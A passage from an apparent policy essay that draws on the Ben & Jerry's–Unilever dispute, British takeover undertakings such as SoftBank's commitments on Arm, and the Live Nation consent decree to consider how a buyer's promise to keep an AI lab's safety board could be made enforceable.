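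Parts of this agreement were better drafted than the Dolans' agreement with Altice. Promises that applied after the closing remained binding. A director who was unlawfully removed could still sue over the removal. The parties also agreed that any breach would cause irreparable damage and that a court could order them to perform. But only Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever owned, could enforce the board's main powers against Unilever.

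The same agreement contained a solution to this problem. Unilever bought the shares through a public offer and completed the merger later. If Unilever's nominees joined the board in between, Ben & Jerry's could exercise or waive its rights under the agreement only if a majority of the independent directors approved. If no independent directors remained, the other directors had to appoint three outsiders. Such rules are common in tender offers. The board needed them from the time the merger took effect, but they expired then.

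### Two decades of influence

The board had some successes. According to the plaintiffs in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, it prevented the closure of the plant in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients, adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ingredients, and restricted some uses of the trademark on human rights grounds. The foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years. In 2018 the company launched a flavor called Pecan Resist to oppose the first Trump administration's policies, and Unilever tolerated it.

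Nobody can say how much of this Unilever would have done anyway. But closing a plant and buying cheaper ingredients both save money, so the board seems to have won some arguments that cost Unilever money. For a long time, the mission also helped sell ice cream, which gave Unilever little reason to fight it. In the law journal note *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, Van den Hoek (2025) attributes the company's early success partly to its politics, which brought it publicity and sympathy.

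### The sale of the Israeli business

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several state pension funds then sold their Unilever shares or cut back their business with the company. Avi Zinger, whose firm had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel for 34 years, sued over the end of the relationship.

Unilever solved its problem in June 2022 by selling Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to Zinger, who could keep selling in the West Bank. The board had not consented. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 on July 1 to sue Unilever, with the two Unilever appointees opposed. Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal and had already closed it.

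The agreement gave each side some support. The board could cite its responsibility for the mission and its veto over licensing the trademark. Unilever could cite its control of finance and operations, and the fact that the veto covered actions "by the CEO", whereas Unilever had made this sale itself. Judge Lorna Schofield's reasoning in a separate case brought by investors also helped Unilever. According to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*, she ruled that Unilever did not have to disclose the board's boycott decision when the board made it in July 2020, because Unilever kept operational control over whether to carry it out. She was applying securities law, not deciding what Unilever owed the board. But on her reading, a board with primary responsibility for the mission could pass a resolution and still depend on the owner to act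 on it.

In August 2022 Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the Zinger deal while the case continued, because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He refused even though the parties had agreed in their contract that any breach would cause such harm. Federal courts may treat that kind of clause as evidence, but they decide the question themselves. Anyone seeking an injunction to stop the release of an AI model may therefore have to prove irreparable harm even if the contract stipulates it.

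The two sides settled in December 2022, and the sale stood. In return, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and agreed that decisions affecting the mission or the brand should have the board's approval. It also agreed to give $5 million to organizations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. A later amendment added $2 million a year, for at least ten years, for Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers. The Class I directors were parties to the settlement, though they had not been parties to the merger agreement. Four years later, their status as parties mattered more in court than Unilever's promise to respect the board's authority.

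### Gaza, Trump and the chief executive

The dispute resumed about a year later, in December 2023, when the board and the company's managers proposed a statement calling for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors sued again in November 2024. They allege that Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they published the statement, and that it blocked three more statements on Gaza within six months of the first. Fortune (2024) reported a further allegation, that Unilever had blocked donations to Jewish Voice for Peace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. The plaintiffs also say that in January 2025 the head of Unilever's ice-cream division barred a post for Inauguration Day because it mentioned Donald Trump.

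Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and argued that the posts were partisan. The Ben & Jerry's charter does describe the company's mission as "progressive, nonpartisan". The directors replied that the company had criticized administrations of both parties for four decades. Reasonable people could disagree about a post attacking a president by name, and the agreement didn't appoint anyone to settle such disagreements quickly.

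In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it intended to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than thirty years. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of retaliating for its activism on social media. According to the plaintiffs, Stever's performance review had faulted him for repeatedly giving in to the board, and Unilever had already made its decision when it gave the board four days to respond. Unilever maintains that it tried to consult the directors, that they would not engage, and that Stever resigned voluntarily. Even on the plaintiffs' version, the agreement required Unilever only to consult the board in good faith, after which it could still have dismissed him.

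The merger agreement also protected the foundation's funding only weakly. It guaranteed the annual charitable contributions for ten years, after which Unilever could end them if the foundation's activities and performance stopped being "reasonably acceptable" to it. In 2025, with the lawsuit under way, Unilever ordered the first audit of the foundation in 24 years. The plaintiffs say it also withheld most of a scheduled payment until the auditors had finished.

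### New rules under Magnum

On December 6, 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Amsterdam-based Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept just under 20 percent of it. The plaintiffs' brief quotes Magnum's assurance to investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's "will not change as a result of the Demerger".

Within ten days Magnum had adopted new rules for the board, including a new code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted past service. The term limit disqualified Mittal immediately and two other directors by the end of the year. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former head of the company's social mission whom the Class I directors had nominated.

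In the spring of 2025, van den Hoek found the board's composition "surprisingly resilient" and a much better protection for the mission than the promises about how Unilever would behave. That was a fair reading of the first 25 years. Magnum then got around the protection without formally removing anyone, by changing the definition of an eligible director and applying it to sitting directors.

Magnum argues that it amended the bylaws lawfully, that the changes largely put existing requirements into writing, and that the directors gave up their objection by accepting earlier amendments in 2022. In a statement in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, it called the new rules "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and promised a refreshed board with an independent majority. A nine-year limit has some support in Britain's corporate governance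 code, which treats longer service as a reason to doubt a director's independence. The merger agreement also required directors to follow Unilever's code of business conduct.

The directors have the stronger argument on the text. The agreement has no term limit, and it forbids Unilever from removing directors in any way unless their own class requests it. A retroactive rule that ends a director's service looks very much like removal. By the plaintiffs' count, most of the directors who lost their seats had served less than nine years, so the term limit explains only some of the departures.

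Magnum also accuses Mittal of misconduct in counterclaims filed on September 4, 2026, described in Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The company called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" and alleged that she had used racial insults about white directors, appointed friends to the board, and steered about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she founded. Her lawyers answered that Unilever executives had previously dismissed these allegations as slander, and she is suing both companies for defamation in San Francisco. The plaintiffs say that the audit found no wrongdoing but that Unilever will not release the auditors' report. No court has ruled on the allegations.

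If the allegations are true, the agreement made it hard for the owner to respond, because only a majority of the Class I directors could ask for Mittal's removal and she had allegedly filled seats with her friends. If they are false, they show how an owner can put pressure on a director it cannot dismiss. A safety board would face both risks, so its members need protection from the owner, but someone other than their colleagues must be able to remove a member who behaves badly.

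### The ruling of August 21, 2026

Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported. Most of the dismissed claims, including the allegations of censorship, concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates. Castel found that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave the Class I directors and the foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf. He did not find that Unilever had respected the board's powers.

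The directors had argued that this reading would make the promise worthless. The decision to sue Unilever in Ben & Jerry's name had to belong to Unilever, the chief executive it appoints, or the board. Unilever had at first argued that it alone could sue in Ben & Jerry's name, and it added the chief executive only after Stever had gone. New York courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a promise to the discretion of the party who made it, so the directors' argument had some legal weight.

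Castel found that the provisions giving the board authority "are in tension with" those limiting the directors' power to sue, as quoted in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026). He ruled against the directors on this point because the agreement listed all the board's powers, and suing for the company was not among them. This reading is hard to fault. The lawyers who gave two named people the right to sue over headcount, and made Unilever pay their fees, could have given the directors a similar right over the mission. But the practical result is close to what the directors had warned of, since nobody independent of the owner can enforce the board's main powers under the merger agreement.

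In the two claims that survived in full, the plaintiffs allege that Unilever missed two payments under the 2022 settlement, one of $2.5 million due to Ben & Jerry's and one of $2 million meant for Palestinian almond growers. Castel held that the directors could pursue these claims on their own behalf but not on the company's, and Unilever and Magnum had agreed to let the claims proceed for now. The directors may also challenge the new eligibility rules, which fits section 9.07, the section that lets individual directors enforce the promise about removals. The main part of the 2000 bargain that the directors can still defend is therefore control over the board's composition, the protection that van den Hoek rated most highly.

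Castel also let Magnum take Unilever's place as the main defendant. Unilever had assigned its liabilities to Magnum and a holding company and asked the court to substitute them. Rule 25(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this when one party's interest in a case passes to another. The directors objected that Unilever had committed the earlier breaches and that a jury should hear about them from the company responsible. They lost that argument, and Ben & Jerry's dropped out as a plaintiff. Magnum told Just Food that this "rightly demonstrates" that the former directors could not sue on behalf of a company that was thriving under its ownership.

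Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation entirely. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports Cohen's claim that the company appointed the directors improperly, and a spokesperson's statement that the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement. The agreement lets the remaining Class I directors fill vacancies in their class, but does not specify who fills them if none of those directors remain. In mid-September, the surviving claims and Magnum's counterclaims were still pending.

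### Redrafting the specimen clause

The specimen clause improves on the Ben & Jerry's agreement by giving the board authority over a specific decision, whether to release a model, rather than over a subject such as the social mission. But the parent company could still describe a delayed release as a financial or operational matter. The clause should therefore state that the board's decision overrides every power the parent keeps. It should also bind the parent directly, because a veto over the lab's chief executive would not stop the parent from releasing the model itself.

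The board would need its own money to pay for tests and lawyers, ideally in a trust that the buyer funds at closing. If the board instead relied on annual payments that depended on the buyer's satisfaction, the buyer could punish it for doing its job. The contract could also forbid new eligibility rules for board members without the board's consent, let an outside institution fill empty seats, and send accusations of misconduct to an arbitrator whom neither side controls. These terms would also address the buyer's reasonable fear that the board would be accountable to nobody.

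One sentence could fix the problem of standing by allowing any current member, or any removed within the past year, to enforce the release rule in their own name. Lawsuits alone would still be too slow. Unilever allegedly blocked the ceasefire statement in December 2023, and the court did not rule on who could sue over it until August 2026. Most AI models become obsolete in less time than that. The clause would also need to forbid release until an arbitrator has decided the dispute, with a deadline of perhaps a few weeks so that the board could not use delay as a second veto.

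A transfer to a new parent is harder to provide for. The merger agreement bound successors, and Magnum claims to be following it. But when the directors warned in court that Unilever might use the spin-off to weaken the board, Unilever replied that the complaint came too early. After the spin-off, Unilever left the case. A safety board would be better protected if the buyer could not transfer the lab until the new parent had signed the same promise directly with the board's members, and if the original buyer remained liable for a few years afterwards. Buyers would dislike both terms because they make the lab harder to resell. Founders would probably need several bidders to get these terms, and would have to ask for them before choosing one.

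## Kraft and Cadbury, SoftBank and Arm: takeover promises in Britain

The Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their case because the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf. Some British takeovers avoid this problem because the buyer makes its promise in public and the Takeover Panel enforces it. The Panel has had a full procedure for enforcing such promises only since 2015, and it wrote the rules after two foreign bidders gave assurances that nobody could enforce.

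### The Somerdale factory

In 2007 the chocolate maker Cadbury announced that it would close its Somerdale factory in south-west England and move production to Poland. When the American company Kraft Foods set out to buy Cadbury in September 2009, it said, "We believe we would be in a position to continue to operate" Somerdale, according to *Kraft rapped for Cadbury takeover*. Kraft bought Cadbury for £11.7 billion in early 2010. A week after shareholders approved the deal, Just Food reported, Kraft said that Somerdale would close after all, with the loss of about 400 jobs.

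Kraft insisted it had "never made a promise or a commitment", according to ConfectioneryNews' *Takeover Panel censures Kraft over Cadbury bid* (2010). Its wording gives that claim some support, because a company that says it believes it could do something has not committed to doing it.

In May 2010, the Panel publicly criticized Kraft for making a careless statement, but closing the factory broke no rule. The Panel's Takeover Code required bidders to prepare their statements with the highest standards of care. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2010), a post on a law blog, explains that a bidder that stated a belief had to hold it honestly and have a reasonable basis for it. The Panel accepted that Kraft was honest. But Kraft did not know the details of Cadbury's phased closure, and it did not ask for more information when Cadbury's representatives said that the closure was well advanced.

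The Panel could not fine Kraft. A parliamentary committee asked the government to monitor Kraft's other promises about Cadbury. The government agreed, but admitted it had "limited powers" to make Kraft supply information or comply.

### Intentions and undertakings

The Takeover Panel had already begun to review its rules. Its *Review of Certain Aspects of the Regulation of Takeover Bids* (2010) proposed that bidders disclose more about their plans for a target's employees. From 2011 the Code also required bidders to carry out their stated intentions, though they could plead a material change of circumstances.

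Pfizer tried to buy the drug company AstraZeneca in 2014. According to Fortune (2016), Pfizer called its vague long-term commitment to Britain "legally binding", and its chief executive then told members of Parliament to expect job cuts. Pfizer withdrew its bid, so whether the commitment could be enforced was never tested.

The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) introduced the present system, which took effect in January 2015 and separates what a bidder intends to do from what it commits to do.

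A post-offer intention statement must be accurate when the bidder makes it and rest on reasonable grounds. A bidder that changes its plans within twelve months, or within another period it has named, must consult the Panel and then announce what it did and why. It does not need the Panel's consent, and the change is not in itself a breach. Rules the Panel adopted in December 2017 also require the bidder to confirm at the end of the period whether it did what it said it would. Kraft's remark about Somerdale would count as a post-offer intention statement, so under today's rules Kraft could still close the factory, but it would have to explain why.

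A post-offer undertaking is binding. The bidder must consult the Panel before giving one, label it as an undertaking, and specify how long it lasts or when the promised action will be completed. The terms must be "specific and precise" and objectively assessable, and they cannot depend on the subjective judgment of the bidder or its directors. There is no maximum duration, but the Panel expected bidders to offer more than five years "only very rarely".

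The Panel limits the excuses a bidder can use for not complying with an undertaking. A bidder may attach conditions, but it cannot reserve the right to change course because of its directors' fiduciary duties or a material change of circumstances. It may specify that the undertaking lapses if the Panel decides that an outside event has made compliance impossible. Events that only make compliance harder, or that the bidder brought about, do not count. The bidder also needs the Panel's consent before it relies on any condition, whereas most contracts leave the parties to argue about an excuse afterwards.

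To detect breaches, the Panel requires written reports approved by the bidder's board and signed by a director. It can also make the bidder appoint an independent supervisor. The bidder pays the supervisor, but the supervisor follows the Panel's instructions and reports directly to it, and the Panel can enforce the terms of the appointment. A bidder therefore cannot get rid of its supervisor as DeepMind got rid of its health panel.

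If a bidder seems likely to break an undertaking, the Panel can order it to comply and ask a court to enforce the order under section 955 of the Companies Act 2006. The Panel stressed that these powers work best before a breach, since a court may struggle to undo what a company has already done. Enforcement can also be slow. The Panel first went to court under section 955 in 2017, to make the businessman Dave King bid for the remaining shares in the company that owns Rangers football club. It won, but King did not make the offer until 2019.

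The Panel's own penalties are mostly criticism and exclusion. The Takeover Panel's *2021-2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists private and public censure, and "cold-shouldering", which bars regulated firms from acting for an offender in deals under the Code. This threat matters most to people who expect to do more British takeovers. A bidder may buy only one British company, but its bank will be back before the Panel within months. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Takeover Panel update on its expectations* (2024) notes that the Panel also examines the financial adviser's conduct when a statement of intention falls short.

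### SoftBank's promises about Arm

The Japanese investment group SoftBank was the first bidder to use the new procedure. In July 2016, it offered about £24 billion for Arm, the Cambridge company whose chip designs are used in most of the world's smartphones. The purchase took effect on September 5, according to SoftBank (2016), which started the five-year period for its commitments. City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs as part of £24bn Arm* gives the starting figures from the companies' stock exchange announcement and names the accountancy firm Grant Thornton as supervisor.

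| Subject | On September 5, 2016 | What SoftBank undertook |
|---|---|---|
| UK staff | 1,749 | At least double within five years, to 3,498 |
| Staff abroad | 2,652 | A higher number after five years |
| Technical staff | 76.7% of the total | Keep the proportion |
| Headquarters | Cambridge | Keep it there for five years |

SoftBank attached no conditions to these undertakings (Conventus Law, 2016). It also promised that Arm would give matching undertakings within 45 days of the takeover. Under the Panel's rules, SoftBank would have remained bound if somebody had bought SoftBank, but a new owner of Arm would not have automatically taken on SoftBank's promise. The matching undertakings were a useful precaution because they would presumably have kept Arm bound under any owner.

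Thornton (2016), in *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court*, reports that the judge who approved SoftBank's takeover of Arm noticed a gap in the promise about the headquarters. SoftBank had to keep a presence in Cambridge that was "designated" as Arm's global headquarters, but it did not have to hold board meetings there. The judge treated the adequacy of the undertakings as a political matter and did not rule on it. Thornton acted for Arm in the case.

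The staffing promises also left SoftBank some choice, because it could double Arm's British headcount without creating that many jobs. Lombers, in *Committed to the Deal*, noted that people who joined Arm when it bought another company, Allinea Software, would count toward the British target. ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* reported that some of the new employees had transferred from SoftBank, which the rules also allowed.

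Even the numbers vary between accounts. Lombers describes the technical requirement as a floor of 70 percent, not 76.7. ITPro, reporting on SoftBank's first annual update in 2017, gives 2,220 as the starting number of staff abroad. Arm had added 625 people overseas in a year measured from that baseline, or 193 measured from the 2,652 first announced. Either figure would satisfy a promise to increase the number, but under a promise to increase it by a tenth, the choice of baseline would have determined whether Arm was on course.

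To meet its UK target, Arm still had to hire 490 people within a year in October 2020, according to Design And Reuse's *Arm committed to hire 490 UK staff by September next year* (2020). That implies that it had added about 315 a year until then and had to hire about 50% faster. UKTN (2022) reported that Arm met the pledge, with more than 3,500 UK staff in 2021. The late acceleration suggests that the undertaking made Arm hire people it would otherwise have hired later or not at all.

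The undertakings expired in September 2021. In February 2022 SoftBank abandoned a plan to sell Arm to the chipmaker Nvidia, and in March Arm announced that it would cut up to 15 percent of its staff. Computing's *Layoffs at chip designer Arm hit UK hardest*, citing the Financial Times, put the cuts at 700 jobs in Britain, a fifth of the workforce there, and 550 elsewhere. Arm had thus shed about 40 percent of the people it had hired in the UK during the five years. Some of the fall may reflect the 2021 separation of one of Arm's businesses, which The Daily Telegraph's *Arm cuts 40pc of jobs pledged in deal* (2022) mentions.

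None of this broke the undertaking, which required SoftBank to reach the number by the end of the fifth year but not to stay there. The promise still had some effect, since about 2,800 British jobs remained, some 60 percent more than in 2016. The headquarters has lasted longer than the job total, and in a July filing Arm (2026) gave a Cambridge address as its principal executive office.

At the time of the sale, the former minister Lord Myners doubted that anyone could enforce SoftBank's promises, as City A.M.'s *SoftBank “not a good owner” for ARM laments Lord Myners* reported. SoftBank complied, so no court had to decide whether he was right.

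### Could a safety promise be this precise?

SoftBank's main promise, to double Arm's British workforce, was easy to check. The companies published a baseline that an accountant could compare with the payroll, and a shortfall would have become visible years before the deadline. SoftBank also had little to gain from breaking the promise, because keeping it was affordable. If each additional employee cost £100,000 a year, doubling the workforce would have cost about £175 million a year, less than 1 percent of the purchase price, and the new engineers presumably did useful work.

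SoftBank also said it would preserve Arm's business model and culture, but it did not include this in its undertakings. A bidder for an AI lab would probably do the same, committing to employ a specific number of safety researchers but only stating an intention to keep a culture of caution.

To pass the Panel's test, the specimen clause would need a threshold that a supervisor could check. One version might read:

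> For five years, neither the buyer nor any company it controls will give outsiders access to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations unless a five-member safety board with three independent members has approved the release in a recorded vote. The supervisor must receive the record 14 days before release.

The number of operations and whether a vote took place are both objective facts, and the lab's records should show the number. The notice period matters because a company can release a model in an afternoon, whereas a workforce shrinks over months, so an annual report would reach the Panel too late. The board should also be separate from the buyer's board of directors, because otherwise the duty might depend on the directors' subjective judgment, which the Code forbids.

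Commitments this precise can be met without serving their purpose. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and as training methods improve, a model below the threshold in the fifth year could be more dangerous than one above it in the first. The supervisor could confirm that the board voted but not that it considered the decision carefully, just as SoftBank could keep a designated headquarters without holding a single board meeting there. A buyer could meet a quota of safety researchers by changing job titles. Spending would be somewhat harder to fake, and a commitment of this kind has been made before. In its 2018 bid for the engineering group GKN, Melrose undertook to spend a minimum share of sales on research for five years.

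An undertaking's duration may be a worse problem than its wording. If Google had given DeepMind's founders a five-year undertaking in January 2014, it would have expired in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT appeared. A safety undertaking would have to run for much longer than SoftBank's, or last until a defined event. The Panel does not prohibit a longer duration, but it would want assurances that the promise was lawful.

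### Which sales the Code reaches

Most AI labs are private companies, and the largest are American, so the Takeover Code would seldom apply to them. It covers only companies registered in the UK, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man. Of the 60 firm offers announced in the year to March 2022, one was for an unlisted company, according to the Takeover Panel. In 2025 the Panel narrowed the Code further, to companies whose shares trade in the UK or recently did.

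A promise made directly to founders falls outside the procedure, even when the company is listed, because the Panel does not treat a commitment as a post-offer undertaking if identified people can enforce it themselves. It expects those people to use their contract. Founders who wanted the Panel's help would have to persuade the bidder to make the promise publicly, without addressing it to specific people.

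Undertakings are also voluntary, as Oxford Law Blogs (2016) noted, and few bidders have given one. Financier Worldwide's *The emergence of post-offer undertakings under the Takeover Code* counted three transactions with undertakings in the system's first years. Besides Arm, the targets were GKN and the broadcaster Sky, according to The In-House Lawyer's *State your intentions*. All three sales were politically sensitive. SoftBank made its offer to Theresa May, a new prime minister who wanted to show that foreigners would still invest in Britain, and it had good reason to please her.

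In practice, the Panel can enforce a promise only after ministers or public opinion have pressed the bidder into making it. If the bidder refuses, ministers need other powers, such as national security orders. A bidder under no political pressure can say that it intends to keep a lab's safety board, then abolish the board six months later. This complies with the Code if the original intention was genuine and reasonable and the bidder consults the Panel and announces its reasons.

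## Live Nation and Ticketmaster: a court order that was broken and extended

A bidder for a British company can decline to give an undertaking, but companies merging in the United States sometimes have less choice, because the Justice Department can sue to stop the deal unless they accept its conditions. If they settle, a court enters the terms as its own order, called a consent decree, and can punish a breach as contempt. The concert company Live Nation accepted such a decree in 2010 in order to merge with Ticketmaster. The department later accused it of violating the decree over seven years.

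Live Nation was the country's largest concert promoter. It signed up artists, marketed their shows and often picked the venue. Ticketmaster was the largest ticket seller for major venues, which it served under exclusive contracts. Their merger was worth $889 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Live Nation settles with Justice Department, avoiding skirmish over ticketing practices* (2019). After the merger, an arena that switched from Ticketmaster to a rival risked losing the Live Nation concerts it depended on.

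### The 2010 decree

The Justice Department and seventeen states sued to block the merger on January 25, 2010, and filed a proposed settlement the same day. Two more states joined, and Judge Rosemary Collyer entered the decree in July. The Department of Justice's *Final Judgment* (2010) contained structural and behavioral remedies.

The order's structural terms required Ticketmaster to sell Paciolan, a smaller ticketing business. Ticketmaster also had to offer AEG, a rival promoter and venue owner, a permanent license to its main ticketing software, including the source code. It had to sell tickets under AEG's brand until AEG could run its own system, for up to five years. The department hoped these measures would produce two serious competitors in ticketing.

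The behavioral rules dealt with Live Nation's hold over venues. For ten years, they prohibited the merged company from retaliating against a venue for using or considering another ticket seller. They also prohibited it from offering concerts on the condition that a venue not use Ticketmaster's rivals.

The wording of these rules made them hard to enforce. Under the order, Live Nation retaliated only if it withheld concerts, or offered them on worse terms, "for the purpose of punishing or disciplining" the venue. Pursuing a better deal with a competing venue did not count. Evidence of where Live Nation had or had not put on shows was "not alone sufficient" to prove a breach or create a presumption of one. An arena that lost every Live Nation concert in the month after it left Ticketmaster would still need evidence of Live Nation's motive.

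The decree was this cautious because promoters also move shows over dates, rent or the size of the hall. Treating each lost concert as a breach would have guaranteed Live Nation's shows to any venue that left Ticketmaster. But enforcement then depended on an executive stating the threat explicitly and a venue reporting it to the government. The decree provided no outside monitor to look for such threats. The department could inspect records and interview staff, but it first needed a reason to do so.

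### Six unnamed venues

The Justice Department set out its evidence in January 2020 in its *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020). It alleged violations from 2012 until at least March 2019 and described six venues, but did not name them, to protect those that had given evidence.

In 2017, Venue A asked for bids for a two-year ticketing contract. It had not asked about concerts, but Live Nation's regional promoter joined Ticketmaster's staff at the meeting and threatened to withhold shows. When the venue said that a competitor had offered better terms, the promoter replied that the offer would not be better if the venue got fewer shows. Live Nation had expected to book three or four concerts a year there but booked none in the year after the venue switched.

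Live Nation had discussed bookings with Venue B about once a week, but the calls stopped when the venue chose a rival to Ticketmaster. A month later the venue returned to Ticketmaster for unrelated reasons, and Live Nation began planning concerts there again because the venue was "back in the family". A Venue C executive reported that Ticketmaster's president had promised a "nuclear" response and said he would deny saying so. After Venue E refused to switch to Ticketmaster, the number of Live Nation shows there fell by almost half between 2011 and 2015.

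Venue D is the most instructive case because the alleged breach worked so well that it left no trace in the bookings. In 2018, a Ticketmaster executive warned that the venue's concerts were at risk, and the venue turned down a competitive bid and renewed its contract. An outsider would have seen a satisfied customer, since only the people in the conversation knew about the warning.

The department argued that Live Nation's reputation had spread until venues expected punishment, so the company hardly needed to threaten anybody. In a comment on the latest settlement, AEG (2026) describes a venue that used AEG's ticketing company, AXS, and asked why Live Nation had taken a show elsewhere and whether there was an issue. The answer was, "Issue? – three letters. Can you guess what they are?" AEG competes with Live Nation and has an interest in the case, but it makes a fair point about incentives.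 Ticketmaster shares its fees with the venues that sign exclusive contracts, so a venue that complains risks losing income as well as concerts.

Live Nation denied the allegations. It argued that the decree banned it only from withholding all of its concerts, and that the word "provision" covered promotional services, not the concerts themselves. In 2020 it maintained that ticketing had become more competitive, according to IQ Magazine's *Live Nation-Ticketmaster consent decree extended*. Because the company settled, no court decided who was right. But Makan Delrahim, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in the department's *Court Enters Judgment That Significantly Modifies and Extends Consent Decree* (2020) that "Live Nation broke the promises they made to the court and the American people."

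### A longer decree with a price list

The new version extended the main restrictions by five and a half years, to December 31, 2025. Most ticketing contracts last three to five years, so the department expected venues to get one full round of negotiations without threats.

The parties filed an *Amended Final Judgment* (Department of Justice, 2020) that fixed several weaknesses. It made clear that withholding a single concert could be a breach. The department would select a monitoring trustee, paid by Live Nation, with full access to the company's staff and records. Live Nation's chief executive had to certify compliance every year. At the start of each ticketing negotiation, the company had to give the venue a copy of the decree and encourage it to report violations. It also had to waive any contract term that required the venue to tell Live Nation if it talked to the government.

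The department now had to show only that a breach was more likely than not, whereas courts normally require clear and convincing evidence to hold a company in contempt. It could also bring a case up to four years after the decree expired. But the old rule about bookings stayed in place, and a pattern of lost concerts still created no presumption of retaliation.

Live Nation paid $3 million toward the department's costs. The settlement imposed no fine for the six alleged cases, but it set a penalty of $1 million for each future violation. All threats to one venue during one contract cycle counted as a single violation, and carrying out the threat counted as a second. At that rate, the six cases would have cost Live Nation about $9 million if each fell within one cycle. The company's revenue in 2025 was $25.2 billion (Kennedy, 2026, *Live Nation Pushes for DOJ Settlement After Judge Narrows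 Antitrust Case*), or roughly $9 million every three hours.

The $1 million penalty was probably far too small to meet the deterrence condition, *p* × *S* > *G*. If an arena sells 400,000 tickets a year and Ticketmaster earns $2 on each after paying the venue's share, a four-year contract is worth $3.2 million. A threat that raises Ticketmaster's chance of winning the contract by 50 percentage points is then worth $1.6 million. If one threatened venue in five reports the threat and the department can prove half of the reported cases, *p* is 0.1 and the expected penalty is $100,000, a sixteenth of the gain.

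The penalty would have to exceed $16 million to deter the threat at that rate of detection. Even if every threat were detected, a $1 million penalty would leave the company $600,000 ahead. The inputs are guesses, and a smaller venue would be worth less. But the calculation omits a large part of the gain, because punishing one arena frightens other arenas.

The decree allowed harsher responses. A court could hold Live Nation in contempt or extend the restrictions again, and the government could still sue to break up the company. Losing Ticketmaster would hurt Live Nation far more than any schedule of fines. But the company had some reason to think a breakup was unlikely, because the Justice Department had just responded to seven years of alleged violations by extending the same remedy.

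### The suit to break up the company

The Justice Department stopped relying on the decree in May 2024. With 30 state and district attorneys general, it sued Live Nation in New York for monopolization and asked the court to make the company sell Ticketmaster. Ten more states joined the suit that August. The plaintiffs alleged that Ticketmaster controlled at least 80 percent of ticketing at major concert venues, according to Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*. They also alleged that Live Nation controlled about 60 percent of concert promotion at those venues and 60 of the top 100 amphitheaters.

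AEG's comment cites trial testimony that the pressure continued under the amended decree. H-E-B Center in Texas went back to Ticketmaster after Live Nation threatened to withhold shows. The ticket seller SeatGeek offered venues "retaliation insurance", which suggests that customers took the risk seriously. Barclays Center in Brooklyn lost Live Nation concerts when it moved to SeatGeek and regained them when it moved back.

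Even the Barclays evidence has more than one explanation. A competing arena opened on Long Island in late 2021, around the time of the switch, and would have drawn some concerts away whatever Live Nation intended. The new arena is a weaker explanation for the recovery after Barclays returned to Ticketmaster. A judge ruling on retaliation would need to separate the two causes, probably with little evidence from emails.

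In February 2026 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out part of the case, and the trial began on March 2. Three days later Michael Rapino, Live Nation's chief executive, met Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the antitrust division, to negotiate, according to JamBase's *Justice Department & Live Nation Reportedly Reach Settlement In Antitrust Case*. They signed a term sheet that evening. AEG, citing discussions in open court, notes that the department's own trial team had not known about it. *DOJ Deal With Live Nation Throws Antitrust Trial Into Disarray* reported that nobody had filed the term sheet with the court by the following Monday morning, and that Subramanian ordered Rapino to appear the next day and answer questions.

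The settlement lets Live Nation keep Ticketmaster and extends the consent decree again.

| | 2010 decree | 2020 amendment | Settlement proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 years | 5½ more years | 8 more years |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes, with clearer wording | Yes |
| Outside monitor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed penalty per violation | None | $1 million | $5 million |
| Exclusive ticketing contracts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed for up to four years |

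On the assumptions above, the new penalty reported in Manatt's *Live Nation and Ticketmaster's Surprise DOJ Settlement* would have an expected value of $500,000, still less than a third of what a threat is worth. Live Nation would also give up 13 exclusive booking agreements with amphitheaters, cap ticketing service fees at 15 percent in its own amphitheaters, and set aside $280 million for the states' claims.

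AEG objects that the proposed ban on retaliation has wide exceptions, including one for decisions based on a rival's ticketing "capabilities". It also calculates that the limits on exclusive contracts would open about 170 of the roughly 7,500 events a year at major venues to rival ticket sellers. The fee cap and the booking agreements are better designed. Anyone with a receipt can check whether a fee is within the 15 percent cap, without having to prove why Live Nation charged it.

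### What the jury decided

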